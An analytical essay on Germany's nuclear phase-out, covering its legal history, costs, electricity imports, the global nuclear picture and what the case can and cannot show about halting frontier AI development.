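# The German nuclear phase-out as evidence that societies can give up a technology, and its limits for AI

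## What Germany did, and what is claimed from it

The German nuclear phase-out, or *Atomausstieg*, is the country's legally mandated end to commercial nuclear power. Parliament first enacted it in 2002, and the last three reactors shut down on 15 April 2023. In between, one government extended the reactors' operating lives, then reversed the extension a few months later. In March 2026, the German international broadcaster DW reported that 37 reactors had operated since 1961 and had supplied up to 30% of the nation's electricity.

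Some writers on artificial intelligence treat this history, or that of nuclear power generally, as evidence on whether a society could slow or stop frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI models and work on their successors. The summary "Germany gave up nuclear power" omits details that affect how good this evidence is: when reactor construction stopped, which reactors closed when, and what the law already provided before the Fukushima accident.

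### Protest, Chernobyl and the law of 2002

In the post-war decades all the main West German parties backed nuclear power. Gerd Winter (2013), in *The Rise and Fall of Nuclear Energy Use in Germany*, counts 32 commercial reactors built between 1962 and 1989. Winter, a law professor in Bremen, had also acted as counsel in nuclear lawsuits and describes himself as a long-time participant observer, so his explanations need a little more caution than his dates.

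Opposition started locally. In 1975 protesters occupied the building site of a planned plant at Wyhl, on the upper Rhine, for nine months. The courts upheld the plant's first licence, but the state government would not issue further permits while the protests went on, and the plant was never finished. At Brokdorf, near the mouth of the Elbe, about 50,000 people rallied in 1981, but the plant went into operation in 1986. Lawsuits mostly failed too. Lower courts were sometimes critical of the reactors, but higher courts normally corrected their rulings.

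Party politics changed the national debate. The Greens, who had grown largely out of the anti-nuclear movement, entered the federal parliament in 1983 and a year later proposed closing every nuclear installation immediately, but they had no majority. In April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, and the consensus between the big parties broke down. The Social Democrats resolved in 1987 to end nuclear power, while the governing Christian Democrats and Free Democrats voted down their bill. For some years the dispute was fought through administrative decisions. States under Social Democratic control demanded so much paperwork from operators that approvals stalled. The federal environment minister ordered these states to speed up, and the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the minister had the power to do so.

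None of this reduced output much. In 1990, when Germany reunified and its eastern reactors closed over safety flaws, nuclear power still produced about a quarter of the country's electricity. The share peaked at 30.7% in 1999, according to Winter's figures. By then, a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens committed to an "irreversible" exit had been in office for a year.

That coalition first reached an agreement with the four largest electricity companies, which ran the plants through subsidiaries, and then turned it into law in 2002. The law banned new nuclear power plants. It gave each existing plant a fixed amount of electricity that it could still produce, based on a total operating life of about 32 years, and operators could transfer allowances from older plants to newer ones. Each plant would close when it had used up its allowance, rather than on a fixed date, and the last was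 expected to close around 2021. Stade closed in 2003 and Obrigheim in 2005, which left 17 plants.

### The reversal, Fukushima and the last closures

In 2009 the Christian Democrats under Angela Merkel formed a government with the Free Democrats and called nuclear power a "bridge technology" on the way to renewable energy. The government reached a new agreement with the plant operators in September 2010, and a law followed in December. Plants from before 1980 got an average of eight more years and newer ones 14, and in return the operators accepted a tax on nuclear fuel. The Heinrich Böll Foundation, which is close to the Greens, notes in *The Clear Benefits of Phasing Out Nuclear Power* that the Brokdorf plant could then have run until 2033. The ban on new plants stayed in force. Nuclear power's share of electricity generation in 2010 was 22.4%.

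The extension had been law for about three months when an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan on 11 March 2011. Within days Merkel's government declared a three-month moratorium, during which all 17 German reactors would undergo a safety review. The seven oldest had to shut down immediately, an eighth that was already idle because of technical problems had to stay off, and the other nine kept running.

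Merkel's stated reason was that if a country as technically advanced as Japan could not prevent such an accident, nuclear power needed fundamental rethinking. Winter adds an electoral reason, which is that several state elections were approaching and the governing parties feared heavy losses. On 26 March some 250,000 people marched in the largest anti-nuclear demonstration Germany had seen. A government-appointed ethics commission then advised on how to phase out nuclear power, and in the summer parliament made the exit final. The law required eight of the 17 reactors to close that year and the rest to close in stages by the end of 2022, according to OSW (2023), a Polish state-funded institute that studies Germany and eastern Europe.

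The 2011 law resumed a phase-out that Germany had begun in 2002 and interrupted for one winter, though it is easily mistaken for the original decision. It cancelled the extra electricity production allowed a few months earlier, permanently closed the eight reactors that had already been halted, and set closing dates for the other nine. The last closing date was within about a year of the one expected under the 2002 law.

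The operators sued over the accelerated exit. On 6 December 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court found it essentially constitutional, but ruled that the companies were due adequate compensation for investments they had made in good faith because of the 2010 extension, and for electricity quantities allotted under the 2002 law that some of them could not use up before the new closing dates. They were owed nothing for the extra years themselves, which parliament had granted in 2010 and withdrawn in 2011. Estimates at the time put the claims of E.ON, RWE and Vattenfall at €19 billion. In March 2021 the federal government settled with all four operators for about €2.4 billion, and they dropped their suits. That is a small sum for closing an industry by law, probably in good part because the companies had accepted limited lifetimes in the agreement behind the 2002 law.

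In 2021 Germany's six remaining reactors supplied 13.3% of its electricity. Three of them, including Brokdorf, shut down at the end of that year. The last three, Isar 2, Neckarwestheim 2 and Emsland, were due to close at the end of 2022. In February 2022, however, Russia invaded Ukraine, and the gas supply that German energy policy relied on became uncertain. The government first proposed to keep two of the three reactors available into the spring of 2023. In October Chancellor Olaf Scholz decided that all three would run until 15 April 2023.

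Germany's last reactors had a combined capacity of 4.3 gigawatts and made 5% of the country's electricity in their last full month, according to The Conversation. Dieter Krone, mayor of the town beside the Emsland plant, told Fortune (2023) that the staff would feel "a moment of sadness". He was hoping for a hydrogen industry. The German Federal Foreign Office's *Germany's position on nuclear power* (2024) acknowledges that many countries met the decision with "a lack of understanding".

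### Three claims, and the evidence each would need

The German exit is not a standard example in writing on AI. Sophia Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. She sorts them under the early control of nuclear technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation, with no heading for national phase-outs. Where these works discuss civil nuclear power, they mostly propose borrowing its safety rules, incident reporting, and liability law. The argument from Germany appears in a handful of essays, mostly from 2023, which use it for different purposes.

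One claim drawn from the German phase-out is that a rich democracy can give up a technology that works and has value. Jeffrey Heninger argues this in *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. He describes Germany as having made a costly political choice after an accident "vaguely like a warning shot". Supporters of the exit make a similar argument, but more approvingly. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Understanding the German Nuclear Exit*, published in the month the last reactors closed, presents the exit as the outcome of fifty years of democratic argument about risk.

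This claim needs evidence that the reactors could have kept running, that politics rather than economics closed them, and that Germany lost something as a result. The chronology supports much of the first point. The plants had licences, their owners had fought for more years and won them, and in the winter of 2022 the government itself wanted their electricity. The evidence that politics was the cause is more mixed. AI Impacts notes that no work on new reactors began after 1982, partly because regulation had raised the cost, so the ban parliament passed in 2002 covered something no company had started in twenty years. Retiring plants early when they were already paid for was the clearly political decision. How much Germany lost by it depends on estimates of what would have happened otherwise, and on what other sources of electricity were available, since a country that replaces one power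 source with another at modest cost has shown less self-denial than one that goes without.

The size of the loss also matters to people who want AI stopped. Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher favour a halt, but their *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cautions that no historical analogy is perfect, because the technologies societies held back often had only modest short-term benefits. It is also unclear whether anyone could repeat the phase-out on purpose. The trigger in 2011 was an accident 9,000 kilometres away, and AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* describes public opposition as powerful but not easy "to predict or steer".

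Matthew Barnett (a different Barnett) cites the German moratorium for a different purpose in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), as proof that a temporary halt can become permanent. He means it as a warning that a brief pause in AI development, which he might accept, could become a long one, which he thinks would do more harm than good. The German halt did become permanent for eight reactors, which were shut down for a planned three months and never restarted.

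It is harder to say whether the moratorium caused the phase-out. Germany would probably have returned to the exit after Fukushima anyway. The exit had been law for eight years, the Social Democrats and Greens had never given it up, and the ban on new plants had never lapsed. The nine reactors that kept running during the moratorium also received closing dates. Germany therefore seems to have used the pause to return to a ban it had only just relaxed, and a pause on AI with no such law behind it would lack that starting point. A single case can also show only that a pause sometimes ends in a ban, not how often. Matthew Barnett lists several moratoriums that ended quickly, including the one biologists adopted in 1974 on recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from different organisms.

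A much larger claim is that humanity can stop a technology. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, a page of the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that humanity can stop AI. The page draws an engineering lesson from nuclear power, that AI chips and data centres should have a rapid emergency shutdown, as reactors do.

Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who works on AI governance, makes the broadest historical case for the claim with a collection of instances of technological restraint. His list includes a 250-year ban on firearms in Tokugawa Japan, nuclear-powered aircraft, weather warfare, a Soviet precursor of the internet, and the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, most of which they dropped. Maas thinks the true number of cases is higher because technologies that nobody built leave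 few records. He therefore thinks that people who call a new technology inevitable are relying on a biased sample.

Maas cautions that the motives behind the listed cases are hard to establish afterwards. Some projects were dropped because they looked unworkable or too expensive, others because of bureaucratic feuds, and only a few out of real concern about risk, treaties or public opinion. He also says that several conditions that helped in the past look weaker for AI, such as a long wait for an uncertain payoff with no profit along the way, or a single institution in charge of the whole effort. He concludes that restraint on AI deserves study, not that it would be wise.

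Most of Maas's examples also differ from the German one because they are projects that a government dropped before they came into wide use. Germany closed an industry that had supplied homes and factories for half a century, which is harder to do and makes the case interesting. But it did so only within its own borders. Winter explains that European and international law left Germany free to stop and every other state free to continue. A claim about humanity needs worldwide figures, which a chronology of German law cannot provide. These would show whether other countries closed their reactors or built more, and how much of what Germany stopped they took up in its place, which is called displacement.

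## What Germany gave up, and what took its place

One objection to the German example is that Germany gave up very little if other power sources were good substitutes for nuclear. By 2011 nuclear power was a mature technology, and coal, gas and wind plants fed the same electricity into the same grid.

Germany did not run short of electricity when it closed its reactors, so any loss must lie in money, health or carbon emissions. Measuring that loss requires a counterfactual, an estimate of what German power plants would have done if the reactors had kept running. Much of the disagreement over the phase-out comes from people using different counterfactuals, often without stating them.

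### Coal, gas and imports

The most careful estimate of the social cost of the closures after Fukushima is €3 to €8 billion a year (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha 2022, *The Private and External Costs of Germany’s Nuclear Phase-Out*). Coal-fired plants and net imports (electricity bought from abroad minus electricity sold abroad) replaced most of the lost output. Most of the cost comes from deaths caused by air pollution from burning fossil fuels. Divided among about 83 million residents, the total is about €36 to €96 per person per year.

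The economists describe their method at length in a working paper of the same title (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020). They collected hourly data for 2010 to 2017 on electricity demand, weather, fuel prices and the features of each large power plant. They trained a random forest, a machine-learning algorithm that averages many decision trees, to predict how much electricity each plant would produce in a given hour. They also treated each border connection as a plant, so that the same model could predict imports.

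They ran the model twice. One run used actual demand, and the other subtracted the electricity that the closed reactors would have made, assuming an average output of 80% of capacity. The difference between the two runs is the estimated effect of the phase-out. On data held back from training, the predictions accounted for 61% of the variation between plants hour by hour and 93% of the variation in yearly averages, which is the level that matters here.

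The closures removed an average of 53.2 terawatt-hours (TWh) of nuclear electricity a year. A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours, and the German grid now carries about 466 TWh a year. Compared with what would have happened without the closures, hard coal supplied 28.5 TWh more a year, net imports 10.2 TWh more and gas 8.3 TWh more. CO2 emissions from German power plants were 36.3 million tonnes a year higher, or 13%, and wholesale electricity prices were 3.9% higher. Air pollution killed over 1,100 more people a year.

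These increases are relative to an estimate of what would have happened without the closures, so comparing 2010 with 2017 doesn't reveal them. Coal plants produced about as much in both years, and Germany's net electricity exports grew from 3.5 to 33.5 TWh. Without the closures, by that estimate, coal generation would have fallen and exports would have grown even more.

The cost estimate is less certain than the electricity figures. The first draft, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019), put the cost at $12 billion a year. The published range has replaced that number, though some critics of the exit may still quote it. Most of the $12 billion came from valuing each of the 1,100 deaths at $7.9 million. When the economists estimated deaths using readings from air-quality monitors near the plants instead of reported emissions, the damage was about half as large. Their data also end in 2017, before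 the last seven reactors closed.

In return for this cost, Germany got a lower risk of accidents and less nuclear waste. Jarvis and colleagues conclude that policymakers would have to significantly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the exit paid off. A rough calculation supports them. The working paper cites estimates of $330 to $750 billion for the total cost of Fukushima. If euros and dollars are treated as equal, avoiding such accidents would be worth €3 to €8 billion a year only if the ten reactors closed by 2017 would otherwise have caused one every 40 to 250 years. That is one accident per 400 to 2,500 years of reactor operation, whereas the world's reactors have had two on that scale in roughly 20,000.

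Supporters of the exit can reply that an accident near Hamburg or Frankfurt might cost more than Fukushima, and that people may sensibly pay extra to avoid a small chance of losing a whole region. More than 81% of German residents favoured the phase-out in a 2015 survey that the working paper cites. The economists suspect that most people overestimate the risk of accidents and hardly notice air pollution, but public support could reflect both this misjudgement and a sensible wish to avoid disaster.

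### Two campaigners' estimates

*The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (Núñez-Mujica, Pineda and colleagues, 2026) gives much higher estimates, attributing 950 million tonnes of extra CO2 and more than 24,000 premature deaths to the exit by March 2026. WePlanet, a campaign network that wants countries to keep and expand nuclear power, published the report with the Anthropocene Institute, one of WePlanet's funders.

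Their counterfactual assumes that German reactors would have kept making 132.9 TWh a year, as they did in 2010, and counts any shortfall as lost. The shortfall totals 1,086 TWh. They then assume that coal replaced 98% of the loss up to 2023 and gas the other 2%, with a growing share for gas since then. The calculation leaves out imports.

Both assumptions push the total up. Even with the lifetime extension of 2010, most of the oldest plants would probably have closed by around 2020, so keeping output at 132.9 TWh in 2025 would have required another extension or new reactors. The total also depends on what replaced the nuclear power. Up to 2023, WePlanet's figures imply about 0.92 million tonnes of CO2 for each lost terawatt-hour, a third more than the 0.68 million in the working paper by Jarvis and colleagues. In that paper, gas and imports fill part of the gap, and the imports are counted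 as having no emissions. Both groups still find that the phase-out raised emissions, and WePlanet is right that the effect continued after 2017.

Without the exit, Germany would be "much worse off economically", according to a column by a president of the Green-linked Heinrich Böll Foundation, who as a state minister ordered the decommissioning of the Brokdorf plant. Its reasons are that nuclear electricity is the most expensive kind and renewable electricity the cheapest, that waste disposal will cost about €170 billion by 2100, and that nuclear power hinders renewables. The column does not estimate what Germany would have spent if it had kept its reactors.

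The implied alternative is a Germany that keeps spending on nuclear power and therefore builds less wind and solar. That would be a good argument against building new reactors, but the phase-out closed existing ones. Jarvis and colleagues put the cost of running one at roughly $10 per megawatt-hour, when the average wholesale price in 2017 was $41.80. Much of the waste bill was also already fixed by 2011, since closing a reactor early avoids only the waste it would have produced in its remaining years.

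The point about renewables is stronger. After Fukushima, the government raised its target for renewable electricity in 2020 from 30% to 35%. Jarvis and colleagues calculate that the higher target meant about 30 TWh more renewable electricity a year by 2017, and they treat that as the most the exit could have added. By WePlanet's count, the reactors produced about 61 TWh less in 2017 than in 2010. Even if the exit caused the full 30 TWh increase, fossil fuels and imports still had to fill about half the gap.

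### Why growth in renewables does not settle it

In *One Year Since Germany's Nuclear Exit* (2024), Bruno Burger of Fraunhofer ISE, a German solar energy research institute, argued that renewables had replaced nuclear power. The institute's figures are not in dispute. The last reactors generated 29.5 TWh in their final twelve months. In the following twelve, renewables generated 33 TWh more than before, while generation from fossil fuels and waste fell by 26% to 154.4 TWh.

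Burger was answering people who said that coal had taken over from nuclear, and he was right about what changed from one year to the next. But closing reactors still loses clean electricity, even when a country adds more from other sources. The wind would have blown just as hard with the three reactors still running, and their 29.5 TWh could have replaced up to a fifth of the remaining fossil generation, or some of the imports.

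The saving would have been somewhat smaller than a fifth, because some of the extra electricity would have replaced coal or gas abroad. Germany also sometimes has more electricity than buyers want on sunny afternoons and public holidays, and the wholesale price was below zero in 573 hours of 2025. A reactor running in those hours would have displaced very little coal.

### Did Germany import what it had stopped making?

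Another complaint is that Germany closed its reactors and then bought nuclear electricity from its neighbours. Germany went from net exporter to net importer of electricity in 2023. In the table, the figures for 2022 and 2023 are from the federal network regulator, Bundesnetzagentur (2024), and those for 2024 and 2025 are from Bundesnetzagentur (2026). The 2026 figures are from the federal statistics office, Destatis, as reported by Maksimenko (2026) in *Deutschlands Stromexporte legen deutlich zu*.

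| Period | Imports (TWh) | Exports (TWh) | Net imports (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 33.2 | 56.3 | −23.1 |
| 2023 | 54.1 | 42.4 | 11.7 |
| 2024 | 77.2 | 48.9 | 28.3 |
| 2025 | 76.2 | 54.3 | 21.9 |
| January to September 2026 | 49.2 | 48.8 | 0.4 |

The regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, revises these numbers, sometimes by a lot. It first published 2024 imports of 67.0 TWh and exports of 35.1 TWh. It later revised both figures, but net imports changed much less than either.

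Germany's electricity trade balance shifted toward imports by more than 51 TWh between 2022 and 2024. The last three reactors had produced only about 30 TWh a year, so their closure cannot explain all of the shift. Burger and Gandhi (2026) explain in *Electricity generation in Germany in 2025* that 2022 was an unusual year, when German coal and gas plants produced a lot of electricity for export because many French reactors were out of service and prices were very high. By 2026, with no German reactors running, trade was almost balanced again, helped by better wind conditions and more solar panels.

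Germany can also import electricity without being short of generating capacity. Fraunhofer ISE counted about 90 gigawatts of German plants that can run in any weather, against demand of around 75 gigawatts. Suppliers bought foreign electricity because it was often cheaper than running a German coal plant, especially in summer. The think tank Agora Energiewende puts the imported share at about 5% of German electricity demand. Electricity imports are easily confused with Germany's total energy imports, which include oil and gas and have declined, according to Agora.

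The rough calculation below estimates how much of the imported electricity was nuclear. The import figures are for 2025 and come from *Record high for solar generation in each quarter* (2026), published on SMARD, the regulator's data platform. The nuclear shares are rounded approximations for each neighbour's own generation.

| Neighbour | Imports (TWh) | Nuclear share | Nuclear imports (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
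| France | 13.7 | 67% | 9.2 |
| Belgium | 6.2 | 35% | 2.2 |
| Switzerland | 6.5 | 30% | 2.0 |
| Czechia | 2.7 | 40% | 1.1 |
| Sweden | 2.9 | 30% | 0.9 |
| Netherlands | 13.1 | 3% | 0.4 |
| Denmark, Norway, Austria, Poland | 31.3 | 0% | 0.0 |
| Total | about 76 | | about 16 |

The last three reactors made roughly 32 TWh in a normal year, about twice the 16 TWh of nuclear imports. SMARD's own model gives a slightly lower import figure of 14.3 TWh. Electricity Maps' *Electricity Grid Review 2025*, which traces flows across several borders, estimates that nuclear plants supplied 3.9% of the electricity used in Germany, or about 18 TWh. These figures support the critics' point about the final closures, but 16 TWh is only about an eighth of the 132.9 TWh that German reactors made in 2010. Germany also already imported some French nuclear electricity while its own reactors were running.

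None of these methods can identify which plant produced a given unit of electricity, because "electricity is not colour-coded" (SMARD, 2024). They also use average shares, but the effect of the closure depends on the marginal plant, the one that increases its output because Germany buys more. French reactors would have run for most of the year anyway. The extra electricity may have come from a Dutch gas plant or from a French reactor that would otherwise have reduced its output, and average shares can't show which.

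In the first nine months of 2026 Germany imported and exported almost the same amount of electricity, but by Maksimenko's figures it paid €5.7 billion for the imports and earned €4.3 billion from the exports. Much of what it sells is solar power at midday, when prices are low. Solar panels supplied 37.1% of exports in the second quarter, according to SMARD's *Slight increase in generation and consumption* (2026). During the June heatwave, prices were on average twice as high outside daytime hours as within them, so a few reactors running through the evening would have had some value.

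So the objection is only partly right. Households and factories went on using electricity, with imports covering only part of what the reactors had made. But the exit cost Germany billions of euros a year and probably caused over a thousand additional deaths a year during the 2010s.

### What could stand in for frontier AI

Electricity is unusually easy to replace, since a kettle works the same on coal as on uranium, whereas AI models differ in what they can do. If a country stopped developing successors to today's models, the nearest substitute would be today's models, which could stay in service. In this respect, such a halt would resemble Germany's 2002 ban on new reactors more than the closures of 2011. Narrow models, built for one task, could meet some other needs. AlphaFold, for example, helps biologists by predicting the shapes of proteins, though it cannot write text.

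How good these substitutes are depends on the job. Someone who wants help with a routine letter would lose little, but someone hoping the next model will solve a scientific problem that current models can't would have to rely on slower human work. The objection about ready substitutes is strong in that second case. AI is also far less mature than nuclear power was in 2011, so its users would give up more future improvement by stopping.

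On the other hand, people may find it easier to forgo benefits they have never had, and no factory depends on an AI model that hasn't been built. The Constitutional Court made a similar distinction when it allowed compensation for the reactor owners' investments but not for the extra years of operation they lost. AI companies that had already paid for data centres would presumably claim compensation on the same grounds.

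Benefits that lie in the future could still be large, though. Even if nobody can name the patient a future drug would have saved, that patient loses as much as one who is denied a drug today. Jarvis and colleagues could price the loss from the phase-out because they had years of records of how power plants behave. No such records exist for the abilities of unbuilt models, so nobody could price the loss from slowing AI in the same way. Supporters of a slowdown can assume that the missing benefits are minor, and supporters of speed can assume that they are enormous, because neither side has a good way to check.

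The owners' interests also differ. The four companies that ran Germany's reactors also owned many fossil plants, which earned more once the reactors closed. The working paper estimates that annual operating profits fell by $1.6 billion at nuclear plants and rose by about $0.7 billion at coal and lignite plants. A company whose main business is frontier AI has no comparable way to offset its losses, so it would probably fight a phase-out harder.

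A country that stopped its own AI developers could still buy access to foreign models over the internet, much as Germany buys Danish wind power. Its hospitals and software firms would keep most of the benefit. But its payments would help fund foreign developers, even if it had stopped its own because it considered the work dangerous.

Buying access creates dependence, which is a smaller risk for Germany's electricity than for AI. Germany trades electricity with eleven neighbours and could manage without any one of them because it has enough plants of its own. The most capable AI models come from a handful of companies, mainly in the United States, and the US government can interrupt the supply. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump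 Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, Lawfare, 2026).

That interruption lasted less than three weeks, but a foreign hospital that relied on either model would have had no say in when it ended. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, offer some protection because nobody can recall a copy already on a hospital's own computers. Like Germany's idle coal plants, they would be a backup, less capable than the best foreign models but available when the foreign supply stops.

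## Whether other countries followed, and whether the exit has held

The rest of the world kept using nuclear power while Germany was closing its reactors. Reactors worldwide generated a record 2,702 TWh in 2025, according to the *World Nuclear Outlook Report 2026* (2026) from the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body. By the association's count, construction began on eleven reactors that year, nine in China and two in Russia. In the past 40 years, only 2009 and 2010 had more construction starts.

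Critics of the industry start from almost the same numbers. The World Nuclear Industry Status Report 2026, an annual survey that is sceptical of nuclear power's prospects, puts output in 2025 at 2,703 TWh. The anti-nuclear campaigner Jim Green (2026), in *Nuclear power’s quarter-century of stagnation has no end in sight*, sets out its main findings. Outside China, reactors produced 369 TWh less than in 2006, a drop of 14%. Nuclear power's share of the world's electricity fell to 8.8%, from a peak of 17.5% in 1996. The survey's verdict is "stagnation at best", as nuclear-news' *Gap between renewables and nuclear widens* (2026) quotes it. (It counts twelve construction starts rather than eleven, because it includes one in South Korea.)

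Both accounts are accurate. The association reports total nuclear output, while the critics leave out China or look at nuclear power's share of a growing total. Total output matters most for the claim that humanity can stop a technology, and its recent record shows that humanity has not stopped nuclear power. The critics' figures support the weaker claim that much of the world has held nuclear power back, but only if people did so on purpose.

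### China's reactors did not replace Germany's

German reactors generated 132.9 TWh in 2010. China's generated 448.4 TWh in 2025, more than three times as much, although that was only 5% of China's electricity (Buckton 2026, *Nuclear generation hits fresh record as Asia drives expansion*). Newly opened Chinese reactors added 37 TWh in 2025, according to Carbon Brief's *Clean energy pushes fossil-fuel power into reverse for ‘first time ever’*. At that pace, China would add Germany's entire 2010 output in less than four years.

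The comparison shows how little one country's exit affects the world total, but it isn't evidence of displacement. Germany doesn't import Chinese electricity, and China would presumably have built its reactors whatever Germany did. The nuclear electricity that Germany now imports from France and other neighbours, roughly 16 TWh in 2025, is closer to displacement in the strict sense, though some of it would have been imported anyway.

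The German exit reduced the world's nuclear electricity output. The lost 132.9 TWh equals more than a third of the drop in nuclear output outside China since 2006. Japan, where 18 reactors are still in long-term outage, probably accounts for most of the rest. If German reactors had kept producing as much as they did in 2010, world nuclear output in 2025 would have been about 5% higher.

### Why nuclear power stopped growing

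The wider stagnation began before the closures of 2011, so Germany did not cause it. The table uses Green's figures.

| Measure | Earlier high | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Reactors under construction | 234 (1979) | 73 (July 2026) |
| Share of world electricity | 17.5% (1996) | 8.8% (2025) |
| Operating reactors | 438 (2002) | 411 (July 2026) |
| Output outside China | 2006 level | 14% lower (2025) |

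Worldwide reactor construction peaked 23 years before Germany banned new plants. The German law had closed only two reactors when worldwide nuclear output began to fall after 2006. The World Nuclear Association attributes the fall between 2006 and 2011 mainly to lower generation in western and central Europe, which includes Germany, and describes a much sharper fall in 2011 and 2012 after Fukushima. Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts believes one country's rules can stall an industry worldwide. Even if he is right, the dates rule out Germany's rules as the cause here.

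Most explanations of the slump are based on cost or regulation. The two are hard to separate because safety rules make reactors more expensive and slower to build, and each year of delay adds interest on the loans.

The association attributes four of the seven reactor closures in 2025 to political decisions, three in Belgium and one in Taiwan. As for new construction, the United States, Britain and France have no national ban on reactors, and their governments want more of them. But Chinese and Russian companies were responsible for 51 of the world's 52 construction starts between 2020 and 2025, by Green's count. Price is the most likely reason Western companies have started so few. Markus Krebber, who runs the German power company RWE, said of small reactors that no supplier in the world could commit to a construction time at a fixed cost.

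Reactors need not be slow to build. China's Zhangzhou 2 took 62 months, while Rajasthan 7 in India took 163, and the association attributes China's speed to standard designs built in series. A country with different rules and steadier orders might also build reactors more cheaply. But even China, whose government strongly favours nuclear power, added 120 times as many megawatts of solar power as of nuclear power in the past year, according to Mycle Schneider, who coordinates the Status Report. A megawatt of panels yields perhaps a sixth as much electricity as a megawatt of reactor, so the added solar capacity would still produce about 20 times as much electricity as the added nuclear capacity.

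This comparison is rough, but cost probably stopped most of the reactors that were never built, and regulation accounted for an unknown part of that cost. Political decisions closed some working reactors early. If cost was the main obstacle to building, the worldwide slump is weak evidence of restraint, because companies avoid building what they expect to lose money on even when no law stops them.

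### Did the German example spread?

Several other countries also decided to give up nuclear power, but it is hard to show that any of them copied Germany, because the Chernobyl and Fukushima accidents explain most of these decisions at least as well. Italy shut its last reactor in 1990, twelve years before the German law, partly in reaction to Chernobyl. Belgium legislated for an exit in 2003, a year after Germany. Switzerland decided after Fukushima to build no more reactors, and in 2017 its voters approved a ban on new ones that lets existing plants run as long as they are safe. Taiwan closed its last reactor in May 2025.

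All four have since moved back toward nuclear power. Belgium's parliament repealed its 2003 phase-out law on 15 May 2025 (Couture and van de Wiel, *The Nuclear Renaissance*, 2026), though three reactors still closed that year, leaving two. Italy's Chamber of Deputies passed an enabling law for new reactors in June 2026, but the country has none in operation. The Swiss government asked parliament in 2025 to lift the ban on new plants. Taiwan has begun a "potential reversal" a year after finishing its phase-out (nuclear-news, *World Nuclear Industry Status Report 2026 is out*, 2026).

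Spain is the country that most plausibly followed Germany. In 2019, its government settled on a plan to close all seven of its reactors between 2027 and 2035. They supply about a fifth of the country's electricity. In Heatmap News' *Europe’s Tilt Back Toward Nuclear Is Almost Complete* (2026), Alexander Kaufman recalls asking a Spanish representative of clean energy companies in 2024 what it would take for Spain to drop the plan. "Look at Germany," she told him. "We are following them."

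One unnamed lobbyist's remark is weak evidence of a whole country's motives, but it does show that people in the Spanish energy business saw Germany as a model about a year after its last reactors shut down. Kaufman himself thinks the German example had gone badly wrong by then, because the country had relied on Russian gas to back up its wind and solar power.

On 29 November 2026 the conservative Popular Party won Spain's general election and, with the far-right Vox, a majority in parliament (Euronews, *Spain's Popular Party wins election, secures majority with far-right Vox*, 2026). Both parties had promised in their manifestos to repeal the nuclear closure (Europa Press, *La derogación del cierre nuclear, promesa y reto*, 2026). *Eleições em Espanha. Central nuclear de Almaraz tem peso no voto* (2026), a report by the Portuguese broadcaster RTP, describes the future of Almaraz, the plant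 due to close first, as a factor in how people voted. It was a minor factor nationally. Kaufman says the election "by no means hinged on energy", and housing costs and inflation were also on voters' minds.

The result was therefore not a referendum on nuclear power, but it may still end the Spanish phase-out before any reactor closes under it. The parties have not yet turned their promise into law. Repeal would only allow the owners to keep running their plants, and they would have to decide whether doing so is profitable.

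The same caution applies to the wider revival. Thirty-eight countries have endorsed a goal of tripling nuclear capacity by 2050. The World Nuclear Association itself estimates that more than 550 gigawatts of the capacity governments want by then has no identified project, and that construction would have to start at about six times the present rate. Couture and van de Wiel point out that earlier waves of enthusiasm produced little. The reversals do show that a phase-out law is easy to repeal while reactors are still standing, or when a country is willing to pay for new ones.

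### German politics since the last closures

Germany's own exit has held so far, although Chancellor Friedrich Merz, a Christian Democrat, thinks it was wrong. In January 2026 he told a business audience in Dessau that it had been "a serious strategic mistake", according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. He said that three years earlier Germany should at least have kept its last plants on the grid. In March he said that the decision could not be reversed and that he regretted this.

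Merz governs with the Social Democrats, who reject a return to nuclear power. According to DW, a parliamentary majority for a return would need the votes of the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD), and Merz has ruled out working with that party.

Environment Minister Carsten Schneider, a Social Democrat, defends the exit on its merits. In the German Environment Ministry's *Statement by Federal Environment Minister Carsten Schneider on nuclear power* (2026), he argues that a high-risk technology that still needs state money after three-quarters of a century should not get more. He calls wind and solar power affordable and says the phase-out has made Germany "a much safer place". His argument about state money, like the Heinrich Böll Foundation's argument about cost, works best against new reactors, so his answer to Merz has to rest on safety.

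Pressure to return to nuclear power continues. In November 2026 the expert council of R21, a German think tank, called for a stronger role for nuclear power, according to Euronews' *Kernenergie als Lösung* (2026). However, officials in the economics ministry consider small reactors not yet ready for the market, ntv's *Reiches Fachleute zweifeln offenbar an Mini-AKW* (2026) reports. The phase-out ended nuclear electricity generation in Germany but did not end every nuclear business. Also in November 2026, the federal government was seeking a stake in Urenco, a company that enriches uranium for reactor fuel. taz's *Ausstieg aus dem Atomausstieg* (2026) explains that the exit has left Urenco of no use to its German shareholders, E.ON and RWE, and suggests that the government may also have military uses in mind.

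None of this amounts to a majority. But whether the exit is politically irreversible depends on who can form a coalition, and one election could change that. Parliament had already reversed the exit once, in 2010.

### What dismantling adds

Restarting the plants gets harder each year, whatever a new majority in parliament decides, because operators have been taking them apart and crews have retired or moved to other work.

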